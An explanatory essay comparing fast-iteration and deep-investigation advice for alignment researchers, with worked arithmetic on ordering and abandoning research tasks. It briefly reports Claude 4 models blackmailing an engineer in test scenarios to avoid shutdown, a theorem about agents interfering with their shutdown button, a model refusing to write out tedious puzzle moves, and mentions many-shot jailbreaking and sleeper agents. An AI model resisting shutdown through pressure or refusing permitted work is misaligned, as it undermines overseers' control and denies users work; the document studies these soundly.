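# Fast Iteration or Deep Investigation: Two Competing Pieces of Advice for Alignment Researchers

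## What are the two pieces of advice, and do they really conflict?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and to find out whether they do. Newcomers to this young field often ask experienced researchers how to spend their time, and the answers seem to conflict. Some researchers recommend running many quick, small experiments and dropping a line of work as soon as it looks unlikely to succeed. Others recommend choosing one confusing question and staying with it for months or years, even if it produces no results at first.

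Researchers use "alignment" to mean different things. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants, defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values", and notes that current work leans towards behaviour. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies three aims: AI that reliably does the tasks people give it, AI that does not worsen harmful social trends, and AI that does not seize control from humans. Someone who wants to fix current chatbots and someone who worries about future AI smarter than its makers can easily disagree about what counts as progress, and this causes some of the disagreement about how to work.

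### Three kinds of alignment work

Much alignment research tests how language models, the text-producing neural networks behind chatbots, behave and how further training changes them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure in the AI company Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid a shutdown. The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation, but its rate of misbehavior across three test scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. When the team changed the training responses so that the assistant reasoned about ethics and values while reaching the right choice, the rate dropped to about 3%. Another dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, did as well with 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) as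 the temptation data did with about 85 million.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and why it behaves as it does. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), for example, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and examined the network's internal activity as it wrote the next line. They found activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the second line had begun, though they had expected the model to write word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end. To check that this activity mattered, they suppressed it, and the line ended in "habit". When they injected the activity for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. According to Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), even in this one model the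 team found planned words of this sort in only about half of the poems.

Other researchers work on concepts and proofs, often with no trained model. One topic is the shutdown problem, which is how to design an agent that shuts down when asked, does not try to prevent or cause the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem on this by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The theorem concerns an agent that can interfere with its shutdown button to lower the probability that someone presses it, say from 50% to 10%. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, interfering raises its chance of getting that from 50% to 90%. Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably choose to interfere, given six assumptions about its preferences and planning. Most of these are standard in decision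 theory, such as transitivity (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). A more specific assumption is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Thorstad's reply begins with a dog that would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when its owner asks. An agent's general preferences can differ from its preferences once someone has made a request, so how much the theorem reveals about the difficulty of shutting down real systems is a separate question. Researchers test claims like these without experiments, by using proofs and counterexamples and by finding premises that someone might reasonably reject. Jha and colleagues argue that some of this work has to come before measurement. For example, they think nobody can precisely ask whether interventions that reduce a model's false statements also make it better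 at deceiving its overseers without first separating the different aims called alignment.

### The advice in its strongest form

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues for speed in *My Research Process* (2025). He says that researchers begin a project confused and can learn most of what they need to know only by testing ideas one after another. Weeks or months spent on a failed direction are among their largest possible losses. He therefore advises them to suppose that the current direction is doomed and ask, "how could I discover this as fast as humanly possible?" Early on, they should run the quickest and roughest test that could rule out the direction, because every week saved can go to a more promising one.

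The opposite advice comes from *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, by a researcher who writes as TsviBT and spent about a decade on those problems. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can.) TsviBT writes, "Dwell in the fundamental questions of alignment for however long it takes." TsviBT holds that nobody is close to knowing even how to look for a solution. If that is right, the questions that allow a quick test are mostly ones for which researchers already have adequate concepts, and the important questions are not among them. A researcher who leaves a question whenever results stop coming will therefore leave every important question in turn.

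### How long a test takes and how long a researcher stays

The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different things. A researcher can have a short feedback loop, meaning little time passes between having an idea for a test and seeing its result, and still stay with one question for a long time. Advice to "move fast" or "go deep" can refer to either the length of the feedback loop or the time spent on one question.

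The two can vary freely. Suppose, for example, that a language model does sums correctly except when the conversation has mentioned a birthday. A researcher who wants to know why could reword the conversation and look at the answers, which takes ten minutes, or train a small new model on text with the birthdays removed, which takes three weeks.

| | Leaves the question early | Stays with it for months |
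|---|---|---|
| **Ten-minute tests** | Tries 20 rewordings over two days, sees no pattern and moves on | Runs four tests every working day for 16 weeks, choosing each in the light of the last |
| **Three-week tests** | Trains one new model, finds that the mistakes persist and drops the question | Trains six models in a row over 18 weeks, changing the training text each time |

The researcher who runs four short tests a day for 16 weeks completes 320 tests. At ten minutes each, they take about 53 hours, a little more than one working week. The researcher spends the rest of the four months trying to understand the results and deciding what to try next. A colleague could truthfully say that this person iterates very fast or that they have been stuck on one strange puzzle for months.

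Kutasov and colleagues worked somewhat like this. They ran most of their experiments on training data quality with a simpler form of training, because it was easier to iterate with than reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They count the many dataset variants they tried among the most important elements of the work. They used all of those variants to investigate one problem, why Claude had misbehaved and what would stop it from doing so in situations unlike the tests.

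Work on a question can also continue long after the first team publishes its answer. Anthropic's researchers reported that interpreting what their method showed on a single short prompt took a few hours of human effort. Eighteen months after they published the rhyme result, other people were still working out how far it holds. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that in the larger models of the openly available Qwen-3 family, altering the internal activity for a rhyme changed the word at the end of the line, but they found little sign that the models also shaped the earlier words to lead up to it. Jacopin tested four smaller open models on a single consumer graphics card and could not find the plan at the line break. In the most direct test, Jacopin replaced the whole internal state at that point with the state from a poem that rhymed differently. The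 rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin reads this as a limit on where the original finding applies, not as a refutation of it.

Both advisers recommend short feedback loops inside a longer commitment, though this may not be clear from the slogans alone. Nanda measures a project's overall goal in months, its sub-goals in weeks and its immediate objectives in days, and warns that people who constantly switch without exploring anything properly learn nothing. TsviBT wants researchers to propose complete designs for a safe AGI and then find the fundamental reason each one fails, perhaps five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. Each round is a feedback loop that doesn't require a computer. TsviBT even suggests that researchers ask, after an insight, how they could have reached it faster.

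### When weeks pass with no result

Much of the conflict is therefore only apparent. The two still disagree about how committed a researcher should stay to a direction that has produced nothing for some weeks, and faster testing won't settle that. Nanda advises reviewing priorities often and ruthlessly dropping the less promising directions. TsviBT thinks a long stretch without results is roughly what one should expect from a problem this hard, and so is a poor reason to leave.

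A researcher can make two mistakes. One is to go down a rabbit hole, a line of work that absorbs weeks or months of effort without teaching anything that matters. The other is premature abandonment, which means dropping a direction that would have succeeded with more time. Five weeks without results look much the same in both cases, so a researcher who quits sooner will spend less time in rabbit holes but also abandon more good directions. Persisting longer has the opposite effect.

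Asking what counts as "nothing" helps somewhat. Jacopin's search for a plan at the line break found none across thousands of generated lines, but it was still useful because it showed where a prominent result stops holding for a given set of models and tools. In the birthday example, 80 tests that rule out the obvious explanations are more useful than 80 tests that rule out none, even though neither set has found the cause. The researcher's aim matters too. For anyone who wants present models to behave better, a fall in misconduct from 22% to 3% is clearly progress. TsviBT, who thinks most people in the field do no real alignment research, would presumably ask whether it brought anyone closer to understanding how to design a safe AGI.

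The same experiment also shows how researchers might abandon an approach too early. The first attempt used 10,000 examples of good conduct and produced a fall of only seven percentage points, so a reasonable person could have concluded that training on examples does little. The team then changed what the examples contained and got a far larger effect. But another attempt was fairly easy for them, and people are more likely to write up cases in which persistence worked.

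Staying too long in a rabbit hole is also easier to notice than abandoning a good direction. People who get out of a rabbit hole can count the months they lost and warn others, while those who abandoned a good direction usually never find out unless somebody else takes it up and succeeds. Researchers who persisted stubbornly and succeeded also have a better story to tell than those who persisted and failed. This makes personal experience an unreliable guide to which error is more common, yet most of the advice on both sides rests on it. Nanda draws on research and mentoring, and adds that different people need to hear different advice. TsviBT states that the essay offers its recommendations without evidence or justification. Anyone deciding how to work therefore has to test such advice against arguments, documented cases and studies of how scientists fare when they persist or switch.

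## How do researchers who advise speed tell people to work?

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024, since updated), Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who supervises many newcomers, lists the abilities he values in a collaborator and gives each a rough weight. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, made up of 45% for implementation speed, or how fast someone turns an idea into a finished experiment, and 25% for making the idea work, which includes finding out why a method fails and fixing it. Driving the project's direction counts for 20%, clear communication for 5%, and everything else, such as being a good teammate, for 5%.

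He expects an excellent collaborator who agrees with him on Monday that an idea is worth trying to tell him on Tuesday whether it worked. He wants this speed because language-model research offers many plausible ideas and few ways to tell in advance which will succeed, so the first success may be the fifth or the twentieth idea tried. Reaching the twentieth takes four working weeks at one idea a day but nearly five months at one a week, and many people would give up before five months had passed.

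The weights describe people who work with Perez, and he often chooses the direction for first-time researchers himself, so the 20% doesn't show that direction matters little to a project's value. His tips set aside the choice of project as an important but separate subject. Newcomers who copied the weights without having a supervisor would neglect choosing a direction, which Perez normally does for them. He thinks people can learn most of these abilities in 6 to 18 months of practice. He was still bad at implementing things quickly about six months into his own research.

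### From a chat window to reinforcement learning

Perez tells people to try an idea in its cheapest form first and to skip a step only for a very strong reason. Suppose a researcher wants a language model to write questions that reveal whether other models flatter their users. The steps would go like this:

1. Ask for the questions in an ordinary chat window. The researcher sends 10 to 100 messages to various models and rewrites the instructions whenever the output goes wrong. This takes no code, and an hour may be enough to see whether the idea is hopeless or nearly works already.
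2. Add between one and ten excellent questions to the instructions as examples. Somebody has to write these, and the first step will have shown which mistakes they need to correct.
3. Find a larger collection of suitable examples and put in as many as the model can read at once. Finding the collection takes time, but the model itself stays unchanged.
4. Use best-of-N sampling: the model writes several candidates (N of them), and a second model scores them and keeps the best. Perez considers 8 candidates adequate and 100 great. The researcher now needs a reliable way of scoring, but has few settings to adjust.
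5. Fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired output. The result now depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, so a failure may only mean that the settings were poor.
6. Use reinforcement learning as a last resort. It takes longer, needs more computing power and requires more complicated code.

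This order saves effort, and it also means an early step can test something a later one depends on. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever the reward scores highly, and best-of-N sampling shows what those high-scoring outputs look like without any training. If the best-scoring questions are merely the longest, the reward is faulty, and the researcher learns this before starting a training run. Best-of-N sampling also often scores as well as reinforcement learning, so the last step may be unnecessary.

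However, success in a quick test is stronger evidence than failure, because a model that can't do something when asked may still learn it through training. Perez's sequence allows for this, since a failed step normally leads to the next one, but someone in a hurry could conclude from a failure at the first step that the whole idea doesn't work. A failed training run can mislead in the same way. A commenter on a later post by Perez and John Hughes advises against giving up on fine-tuning before training on at least 1,000 examples, and lists trying only one learning rate as a mistake. Both mistakes save time in the short run but lead researchers to give up too early.

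### One result every morning

Once a project is under way, Perez organises it around overnight experiments. The researcher starts an experiment in the evening, reads the results in the morning, decides what to run next and spends the day writing the code for it. Perez therefore wants frequent experiments to take no more than about 16 hours. A 16-hour run that starts at six in the evening ends at ten the next morning. A 30-hour run started at the same time ends at midnight the following day, so the researcher doesn't see the result until the morning after that and completes half as many rounds.

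Researchers can shorten a run by using a smaller model, asking for shorter answers or replacing reinforcement learning with best-of-N sampling. They can also cut the test set to 1,000 examples, or even 300. Perez advises against using fewer than 300, because that was the smallest number that gave clean trends in some of his experiments for the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks that larger models do worse on.

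Test sets of these sizes are precise enough to detect large effects. If a model misbehaves in about half of all cases, a test on 300 examples will usually come within six percentage points of the true rate, and a test on 1,000 within about three. With 300 examples before a change and 300 after, the fall in Claude's misconduct from 22% to 3% would be unmistakable, but the first attempt's fall to 15% would barely stand out from chance. Researchers who use small test sets can therefore miss a modest improvement that would have grown with more work.

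Sometimes the slow part of a loop is waiting for other people. In an interview about how he chooses projects, Perez describes writing tests for whether models express undesirable aims, such as seeking power. He was paying contractors to write the test questions, and each exchange with them took about a week. One Friday he told his colleagues he would have language models write the questions instead. By the end of the weekend he had working tests and expected he could make hundreds.

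Perez treats an experiment that takes more than a day as a bad sign, and one that needs a month of preparation as a worse one. He allows exceptions for very good ideas but doesn't explain how to recognise them in advance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, plausibly took OpenAI's alignment team many months of full-time work before it produced good results. It became a standard way of making chatbots, and a strict rule against slow starts would have excluded it.

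### What to test first

Working quickly helps only if the researcher picks a useful question. The Stanford computer scientist Michael Bernstein teaches two skills, vectoring and velocity, that he thinks researchers must use together. His *Vectoring in Research* defines vectoring as finding the biggest current risk in a project. Students list their untested assumptions, rank them by importance and uncertainty, and work on only the top one. If they can't answer it in about a week, the question is too broad. His *Velocity in Research* defines velocity as how rapidly they reduce that risk. To increase it, they separate the core, which is necessary to answer the question, from the periphery, which they can simplify, assume or fake.

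Liu and Gillespie, in a later version of *Velocity in Research*, give an example from machine learning. A team wants to know whether video would improve a model that already learns from sound, still images and text. It plans to download videos, extract two frames from each, alter the model to accept them and retrain it. Two weeks later it is still downloading. Liu and Gillespie advise altering the model first and feeding it blank images, then two frames from a single video, and only then collecting the rest. With blank images, the team can find out whether the altered model will train at all, though not whether video helps. If the model won't train, the team has no use for the videos yet.

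Bernstein distinguishes velocity from progress. A student who tries many different ideas in a week and sees them all fail has made little progress but has high velocity, and Bernstein would be delighted. Miranda (2026) borrows the two terms and adds that the student must have learned something from each failure. By the same measure, a student who spends a week writing a thousand lines of clean code but gets no experimental result has low velocity.

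Nanda thinks the length of each round matters because each result decides the next experiment, so extra computers won't shorten the series. Early in a project, it is also hard to tell which experiment will be most informative, but fairly easy to tell which will be quick. He therefore puts quick tests first, using the smallest model and little data, to look for signs of life (early, weak evidence that a direction is worth continuing). Slow, conclusive experiments make more sense later, when the researcher knows what they need to establish.

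Nanda tries to expose a doomed direction by finding a confident prediction it makes and trying to disprove that prediction. For example, the model that gets sums wrong after someone mentions a birthday may do so because birthdays introduce extra numbers. If so, "it's my birthday today" should cause no errors, while a bus timetable should cause many. Either test could show that the explanation is wrong. Nanda prefers several rough tests from different angles to one elaborate test. Using several also gives some protection if one fails for an irrelevant reason.

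### Rough code and careless conclusions

Hughes and Perez (2025), in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, apply the same thinking to code. They separate two modes of work. The first is de-risking, or finding out with little effort whether part of a project can work before building it. Perez spends about 75% of his time in this mode, usually in a notebook, a document that runs code a few lines at a time and shows each result immediately. He used about 50 lines of code to first try many-shot jailbreaking, which gets around a model's safety training by filling the prompt with examples of bad behaviour.

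The second mode begins when the idea looks sound and the project needs more people or computing power. The team then moves the code out of notebooks, writes tests and reviews one another's work, because one bug can force it to repeat days or weeks of experiments. Hughes and Perez find that moving the code often exposes bugs, since notebooks let people run pieces of code in the wrong order. They also recommend storing every model response, so that a researcher can stop a run, change something and resume without losing the responses already collected.

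AI coding agents can slow down iteration. A notebook keeps a large model loaded in memory, so correcting a small mistake takes seconds. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* points out that most agents run complete scripts instead, and may spend several minutes reloading everything after a trivial error.

Before each experiment, Hughes and Perez ask what result they expect, whether it would be useful to know and whether they are changing too many things at once. These questions take a few minutes and protect against the carelessness that worries Nanda. He warns that hurried researchers introduce bugs and lose more time to them than they saved by hurrying. He wants researchers to gain speed by choosing better experiments rather than by pushing themselves harder, and to keep time for reflection. He also warns against quick conclusions, estimating that at least half of all papers are basically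 useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough and often never tested a simple, boring explanation.

Checking for boring explanations can be quick. In *My most common advice for junior researchers*, Lawrence Chan (2026) discusses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 1,023 moves to solve with ten discs. A researcher who saw only that a language model scored zero on it might decide that the model can't reason through the steps. Chan looked at an answer from Claude Opus 4 and found that the model could work out the method but had refused to write out the moves, calling the task "extremely tedious and error prone". Reading that answer takes a couple of minutes. In *Common advice 3*, Chan advises people who stop at the first plausible explanation to ask why it holds exactly one more time than they normally would.

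Nanda warns against constant switching and advises researchers to separate deciding what to do from doing it. He suggests that they check their priorities at least once a day and think about them at greater length once a week. Between those times, they should follow the plan without worrying whether it is the best one. Researchers who work this way can still be ruthless about dropping a direction at the weekly review, but they won't drop it because of one bad afternoon.

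### When nothing works

Bernstein says that nearly every project has a "swamp", a long period in which it is stuck. In a comment under Perez's tips, Sam Toyer recommends Bernstein's way out, which is to test as many ideas as possible in a given time until one succeeds. Toyer adds that the ideas should be distinct approaches. In deep learning, one failed attempt is weak evidence about the general idea behind it, so a researcher gains most by finding the one insight that does generalise.

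Perez agrees that speed helps in a swamp, but says that people who study language models should rarely be in one. He argues that because the field moves so fast, it offers far more easy problems than almost any other. A researcher who is stuck has probably run out of easy work on that problem, and should usually look for it on another.

Bernstein gives nearly the opposite advice. He thinks students typically abandon a project after about a week in the swamp, and he tells them the next project will have one too. He does drop some ideas himself. His group once had designers sketch a new kind of social media feed, decided it wasn't exciting enough and set it aside. But the group had seen roughly what success would look like and didn't want it, which is a better reason to drop a project than being stuck.

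Perez's reply holds only while the easy problems nearby are also important. In 2024 he could reasonably think they were. Each new generation of models could do things that nobody had studied, so new easy problems kept appearing, and a few days of work could open up an important question. The argument fails when a particular problem has to be solved. If a company can't safely release a model until it resists attempts to misuse it, ten interesting results about something else won't help. Perez accepts this and makes an exception for problems that somebody needs to solve. In the interview he says that some safety problems now have to come first because developers must solve them before building more powerful models. Researchers who ignore the exception risk streetlighting, which means working on what is easy to study instead of what matters.

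His own account of switching is also more demanding than the reply suggests. He describes a common trap in which a project makes some progress, but too slowly, and continues because nobody compares it with anything else. To avoid this, he recommends keeping a few specific alternatives in mind. When the weekend experiment with model-written tests went well, he left another project that already had some results, because the new results were better. He tells junior researchers not to divide their time between projects, since someone new who spends only 20 hours a week on one achieves almost nothing. But they can discuss other ideas with colleagues, and pause for a week to test whether a promising one is likely to work before deciding. A researcher who does this leaves a swamp for a project that has already shown some promise, whereas Bernstein's students leave for one whose swamp they haven't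 reached yet.

### Limits that Perez puts on his own advice

Perez says that his weightings apply to highly experimental research on language models and not to interpretability. Nanda, commenting under Hughes and Perez's post, says that interpretability experiments often take minutes or even seconds, and that almost an entire project may consist of de-risking. So interpretability can't be excluded for being too slow. Rather, the particular steps transfer badly, because going from prompting to reinforcement learning is a way to get a model to do something, while interpretability researchers usually want to know how the model already does it.

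Work that depends heavily on concepts is another exception. In the interview, Perez gives the example of model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous flaw so that they can study it. No experiment can determine which flaw would be most worth demonstrating. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about that question, which helped lead to their work on "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour that safety training failed to remove. Yet in his written tips, Perez lists model organisms among the areas where his emphasis on speed applies. The two statements are consistent if researchers think first and then run fast experiments, but a newcomer who had read only the tips might skip the thinking.

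The most serious objection concerns how Perez chooses projects. A commenter on the interview describes his method as starting from whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people discuss. The commenter expects this to produce papers reliably but change almost nothing, because somebody else would probably have done similar work anyway. Perez replies that people who dislike his research should ignore his advice on choosing projects, and that his approach is controversial among alignment researchers, though less so in machine learning generally. The approach assumes that some promising research agendas already exist and lack people to carry them out quickly and well, and he says it is the wrong one for anyone who doubts that.

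He suspects the underlying disagreement is about whether alignment lacks good ideas or people to execute them. The objection weakens his advice on running experiments much less. Someone who agreed entirely with the critic and spent a month choosing a more original question could still do well to start with a chat window and get a result by the next morning.

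## When does the arithmetic favour dropping a direction early?

Perez and Nanda defend speed mostly from experience. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tried to work out from probabilities what a researcher should do first ("stochastic" means "involving chance"). He had made little progress for over a year before adopting the method he describes, and afterwards he finished a project every four months on average. He made other changes too, so we can't credit the method with all of the improvement.

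He used to start with the easy parts of a project. Often he would reach the hard part, meet a fundamental obstacle and have to rethink the whole plan, which made most of the easy work useless. Starting with the hardest part isn't reliably better, because people call a task hard both when it is likely to fail and when it takes a long time. Researchers want to discover likely failures early, but they would also rather spend an hour finding one than a week. He therefore advises starting with the task that gives the most information per unit of time, and he offers two ways to calculate this.

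### Two calculations that disagree

Suppose a project has two parts and both must succeed. The easy part has a 90% chance of success and takes 30 minutes. The hard part has a 40% chance and takes four hours.

One way to decide which part of a project to do first is to compare how much time an early failure would save. If the researcher starts with the easy part, there is a 10% chance that it fails and saves 240 minutes of work on the hard part, or 24 minutes on average. If the researcher starts with the hard part, there is a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes on the easy part, or 18 minutes on average. The easy part should therefore go first, but the difference is only six minutes. The order would reverse if the hard part took two hours or the easy part had a 95% chance of success.

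The other calculation uses a failure rate, λ = −ln(p)/T, where p is the chance of success, T is the length of the task and ln is the natural logarithm. It treats a task as equally likely to fail in any minute of work. The easy part has a rate of about 0.0035 per minute and the hard part about 0.0038, so the hard part now goes first, by a narrow margin.

The answer changes because the two calculations assume different things about when a researcher discovers a failure. In the first, failure appears only at the end, so a four-hour task that fails always takes the full four hours. In the second, failure can appear at any moment, which cuts the average to about 102 minutes and means that beginning with the hard part takes much less time. Steinhardt expects both assumptions to be somewhat wrong in practice.

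Both calculations follow the same rule, which is to divide each task's chance of failure by the time the researcher expects to spend on it and start with the task that has the highest result. They differ only in the expected time, which for the hard part is 240 minutes in one case and about 157 in the other.

The order makes little difference here. When failures appear only at the end, the better order takes 246 minutes on average and the worse one 252. When failures can appear at any time, the averages are about 169 and 170 minutes, so discovering them sooner saves well over an hour whichever order is chosen.

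Order matters more when the tasks differ more. In another of his examples, task A takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, while task B takes two hours and has a 65% chance. Both calculations put B first. If failures appear only at the end of a task, doing B first cuts the average time from 13.8 hours to 9.8. That is useful, but less than the two- to threefold improvement in efficiency he expects from sorting tasks this way. A larger project with many doubtful parts might come closer.

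### Sorting any number of tasks

Under the first assumption, a researcher can sort the tasks instead of comparing every possible order. Steinhardt worries that the time-saved method does require comparing every order, which would make it unmanageable with more than a few tasks, since even ten tasks have 3,628,800 orders. He prefers failure rates partly because people can simply sort by them.

Take any order and look at two neighbouring tasks in it. Call their lengths T₁ and T₂ and their chances of success p₁ and p₂, and suppose that success in one doesn't affect the chances of the others. Swapping the two changes nothing about the tasks before them. It changes nothing about the tasks after them either, since the researcher gets that far only if both succeed, which is equally likely in either order. Only the time spent on the pair itself can change. Once the researcher reaches the pair, the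 average time is:

- T₁ + p₁T₂ with task 1 first
- T₂ + p₂T₁ with task 2 first

The first amount is smaller when T₁(1 − p₂) is less than T₂(1 − p₁). Dividing both sides by T₁T₂ shows that this happens exactly when (1 − p₁)/T₁ is greater than (1 − p₂)/T₂. So the neighbour with the higher chance of failure per minute should go first.

If a list isn't sorted by (1 − p)/T, at least one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, and swapping that pair saves time. Repeating such swaps eventually sorts the whole list, so the sorted list is at least as good as any other, however many tasks it contains. For ten tasks, the researcher does ten divisions and ranks the results. In the two-part example, the easy part scores 0.0033 and the hard part 0.0025, which agrees with the comparison of 24 minutes against 18.

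Mathematicians have known this for a long time. *The Unreliable Job Selection and Sequencing Problem* (2025) covers a closely related problem, in which a machine may break down during any job, and credits the sorting rule for it to papers from 1960 and 1969. Ünlüyurt's *Sequential testing problem* (2025) reviews two decades of work on such questions and gives the same rule for systems that work only if every component works.

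Ünlüyurt also covers the opposite case, where one success is enough and the best order starts with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. Researchers face both cases. The parts of a single plan must usually all succeed, so it makes sense to begin with the part most likely to fail quickly. When there are rival ways of reaching the same goal, only one has to work, and it makes sense to try the one most likely to succeed quickly first. Perez's sequence from the chat window to reinforcement learning is an example of the second case, since a researcher can stop at the first step that works.

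The sorting rule may not find the best order if the results of different tests depend on one another. Finding the best order is then NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method for every case, although one known method produces an order that takes, on average, at most four times as long as the best one. The problem is also NP-complete in general when some tasks must come before others, as when a researcher needs to collect data before training a model on it, but there is a fast method if each task has at most one immediate prerequisite.

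### Changing the tasks instead of their order

Researchers can often avoid having to do tasks in a fixed order by changing the tasks. Liu and Gillespie's video team could test its model on blank images before collecting any data. Steinhardt suggests a similar check on the data, which involves downloading a few thousand examples, reading several by hand and calculating some simple statistics. A team may then learn in an afternoon that a large dataset is unsuitable.

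This is de-risking, and he recommends doing it for every part of a project, as far as possible, before building any of them. In the two-part example, suppose a 20-minute check exposes half of the cases in which the four-hour task would fail, and never raises a false alarm. Doing this check first reduces the project's average time from 246 minutes to about 192. This saves about 54 minutes, nine times as much as putting the two original tasks in the right order.

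He describes several such checks. In experimental work, a team can measure a ceiling on performance by replacing a difficult component with a fake version that cheats, perhaps by looking up the test answers. If the whole system still performs badly, building the real component won't fix it. But the team shouldn't fake the component it is most unsure about, because that would leave the main uncertainty untested. It should also try a simple existing method as a baseline, since complicated methods often do worse than simple ones.

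In theoretical work, the quickest check is often to look for a counterexample. If a planned proof depends on an intermediate claim, one counterexample to that claim rules out the proof, even if the final result is true. A counterexample under different assumptions also shows that a proof technique is flawed if the technique would work just as well under those assumptions.

All of these calculations need numbers that nobody really has. Steinhardt says he made up the ones in his examples, and he sorts chances of success only into rough groups. He is better at predicting how long tasks take, with an average error of about 30% and some much larger misses. He thinks most people could improve at this within a few weeks by recording their estimates and the actual times. Such rough estimates can easily distinguish task A from task B, but they aren't precise enough to settle a choice between 0.0035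 and 0.0038.

### What one failed attempt rules out

The arithmetic so far assumes that a project fails if any one task fails. But a research direction usually allows many attempts. If an approach has three steps and there are ten ways to do each, it has 1,000 possible versions. A researcher who can test each step separately needs at most 30 tests. Often the steps can't be tested separately, because the experiment gives no useful signal until several of them are right at once.

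Someone who tries one version and sees it fail has therefore tested only, in Steinhardt's illustration, "0.1% of the possible implementations" of the idea. This is his main caveat about failing quickly. Like Toyer, he thinks one failed attempt is weak evidence against the general idea, but he adds that it can be much more informative once the researcher finds out why it failed. A cause that affects every version can rule out the whole approach, while a bug or a poor setting leaves it nearly as promising as before.

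He learned this from his own mistake. He once spent months trying different approaches to a problem before he realised that they were all failing for the same reason, although the data he needed to see this had been available after a couple of weeks. His feedback loop was short enough, but he needed to stop and compare the failures he already had, since more experiments would only have produced more of them. The story also shows why assuming that tasks are independent can mislead. When several approaches share a weakness, testing that weakness once is more useful than testing each approach in turn.

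He now tries harder, and earlier, than most people he knows to prove that his ideas can't work. Losing motivation after a few failed attempts doesn't count as proof, and neither does a feeling that something is unlikely to work. When he feels pessimistic about an approach, he looks for an argument that it is doomed, and if he can't find one, he often becomes more optimistic. By this standard, a researcher can drop a direction after two weeks if they have a good reason to, and may otherwise still be pursuing it after two months.

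### When silence counts as evidence

Often the researcher finds no such reason and has only a lack of results to go on. How informative that is depends on how soon good directions usually produce promising results. The following example is invented and isn't Steinhardt's.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 directions are good and that bad ones never produce promising results. If half of the good ones produce promising results within two weeks, 10 of the remaining 90 directions are good, so the chance that a direction without such results is good falls from 20% to 11%. If only a tenth of the good ones produce them that early, 18 of the remaining 98 are good, and the chance falls only to 18%.

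If g is the initial chance that a direction is good and s is the chance that a good one shows signs in the time allowed, the chance that it is good when no signs appear is g(1 − s)/(1 − gs). When s is close to zero, this is almost the same as g, so a lack of signs is informative only where good directions show them early. It is less informative if bad directions sometimes look promising for a while, because a lack of signs is then less likely for bad directions too.

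Whether to leave a direction also depends on what a new one would offer. Suppose a good direction is equally likely to show its first signs in any two-week period. In the fast case, staying gives about a 6% chance of seeing signs in the next two weeks, while starting a fresh direction gives 10%, so switching is clearly better unless it takes a lot of extra work. In the slow case the figures are 1.8% and 2%, and the time needed to read new papers and set up new code could easily outweigh the difference. It would take about 14 weeks without signs in the slow case to reduce the chance by the same proportion as two weeks do in the fast case.

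The case for staying is stronger if results depend on accumulated work. Suppose good directions never show signs before the tenth week. After two weeks without signs, the chance that the direction is good is still 20%, and the researcher is two weeks closer to finding out. Someone who always left at that point would never find a good direction. So a fixed limit, such as the two weeks that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has used, makes sense only if enough good directions show signs within that time.

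### How successive halving loses slow starters

Machine-learning engineers face a similar choice when they tune hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that they choose before training a model. They may have hundreds of combinations to compare. Training every one to the end takes a lot of compute, so they would like to stop the bad ones early.

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, proposed using an existing method called successive halving. With 16 combinations and 64 hours of computing time, it works as follows:

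1. Divide the time equally among the rounds. Halving 16 candidates until one remains takes four rounds, so each round gets 16 hours.
2. Train all 16 candidates for one hour each, measure their errors on data kept aside for the purpose and discard the worse eight.
3. Train the other eight for two more hours each and discard the worse four.
4. Train the remaining four for four more hours each and discard two.
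5. Train the last two for eight more hours each and keep the better one.

The winner receives 15 hours of training, whereas equal division would have given each candidate four. In one of Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments, with 100 candidates, successive halving reached the same low error more than ten times as fast as equal division. In another, with 64 candidates, it was two to eight times as fast.

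The advantage of dropping directions early depends on having many candidates. In an example where the candidates' final errors are evenly spaced, Jamieson and Talwalkar compare a budget sufficient for successive halving with the minimum needed when the budget is divided equally among candidates. For n candidates, the ratio of the two is roughly 4n log₂(n) to n². Successive halving therefore needs about a twenty-fifth as much with 1,000 candidates, but the two expressions are equal with 16. These are theoretical limits, not predictions, but few researchers have close to 1,000 directions to choose from.

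The method also assumes that candidates doing badly now will do badly later. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that, without knowing how quickly candidates improve, nobody can ever be certain that a given one isn't the best. Successive halving discards half of them anyway, so it prematurely abandons slow starters that would have won.

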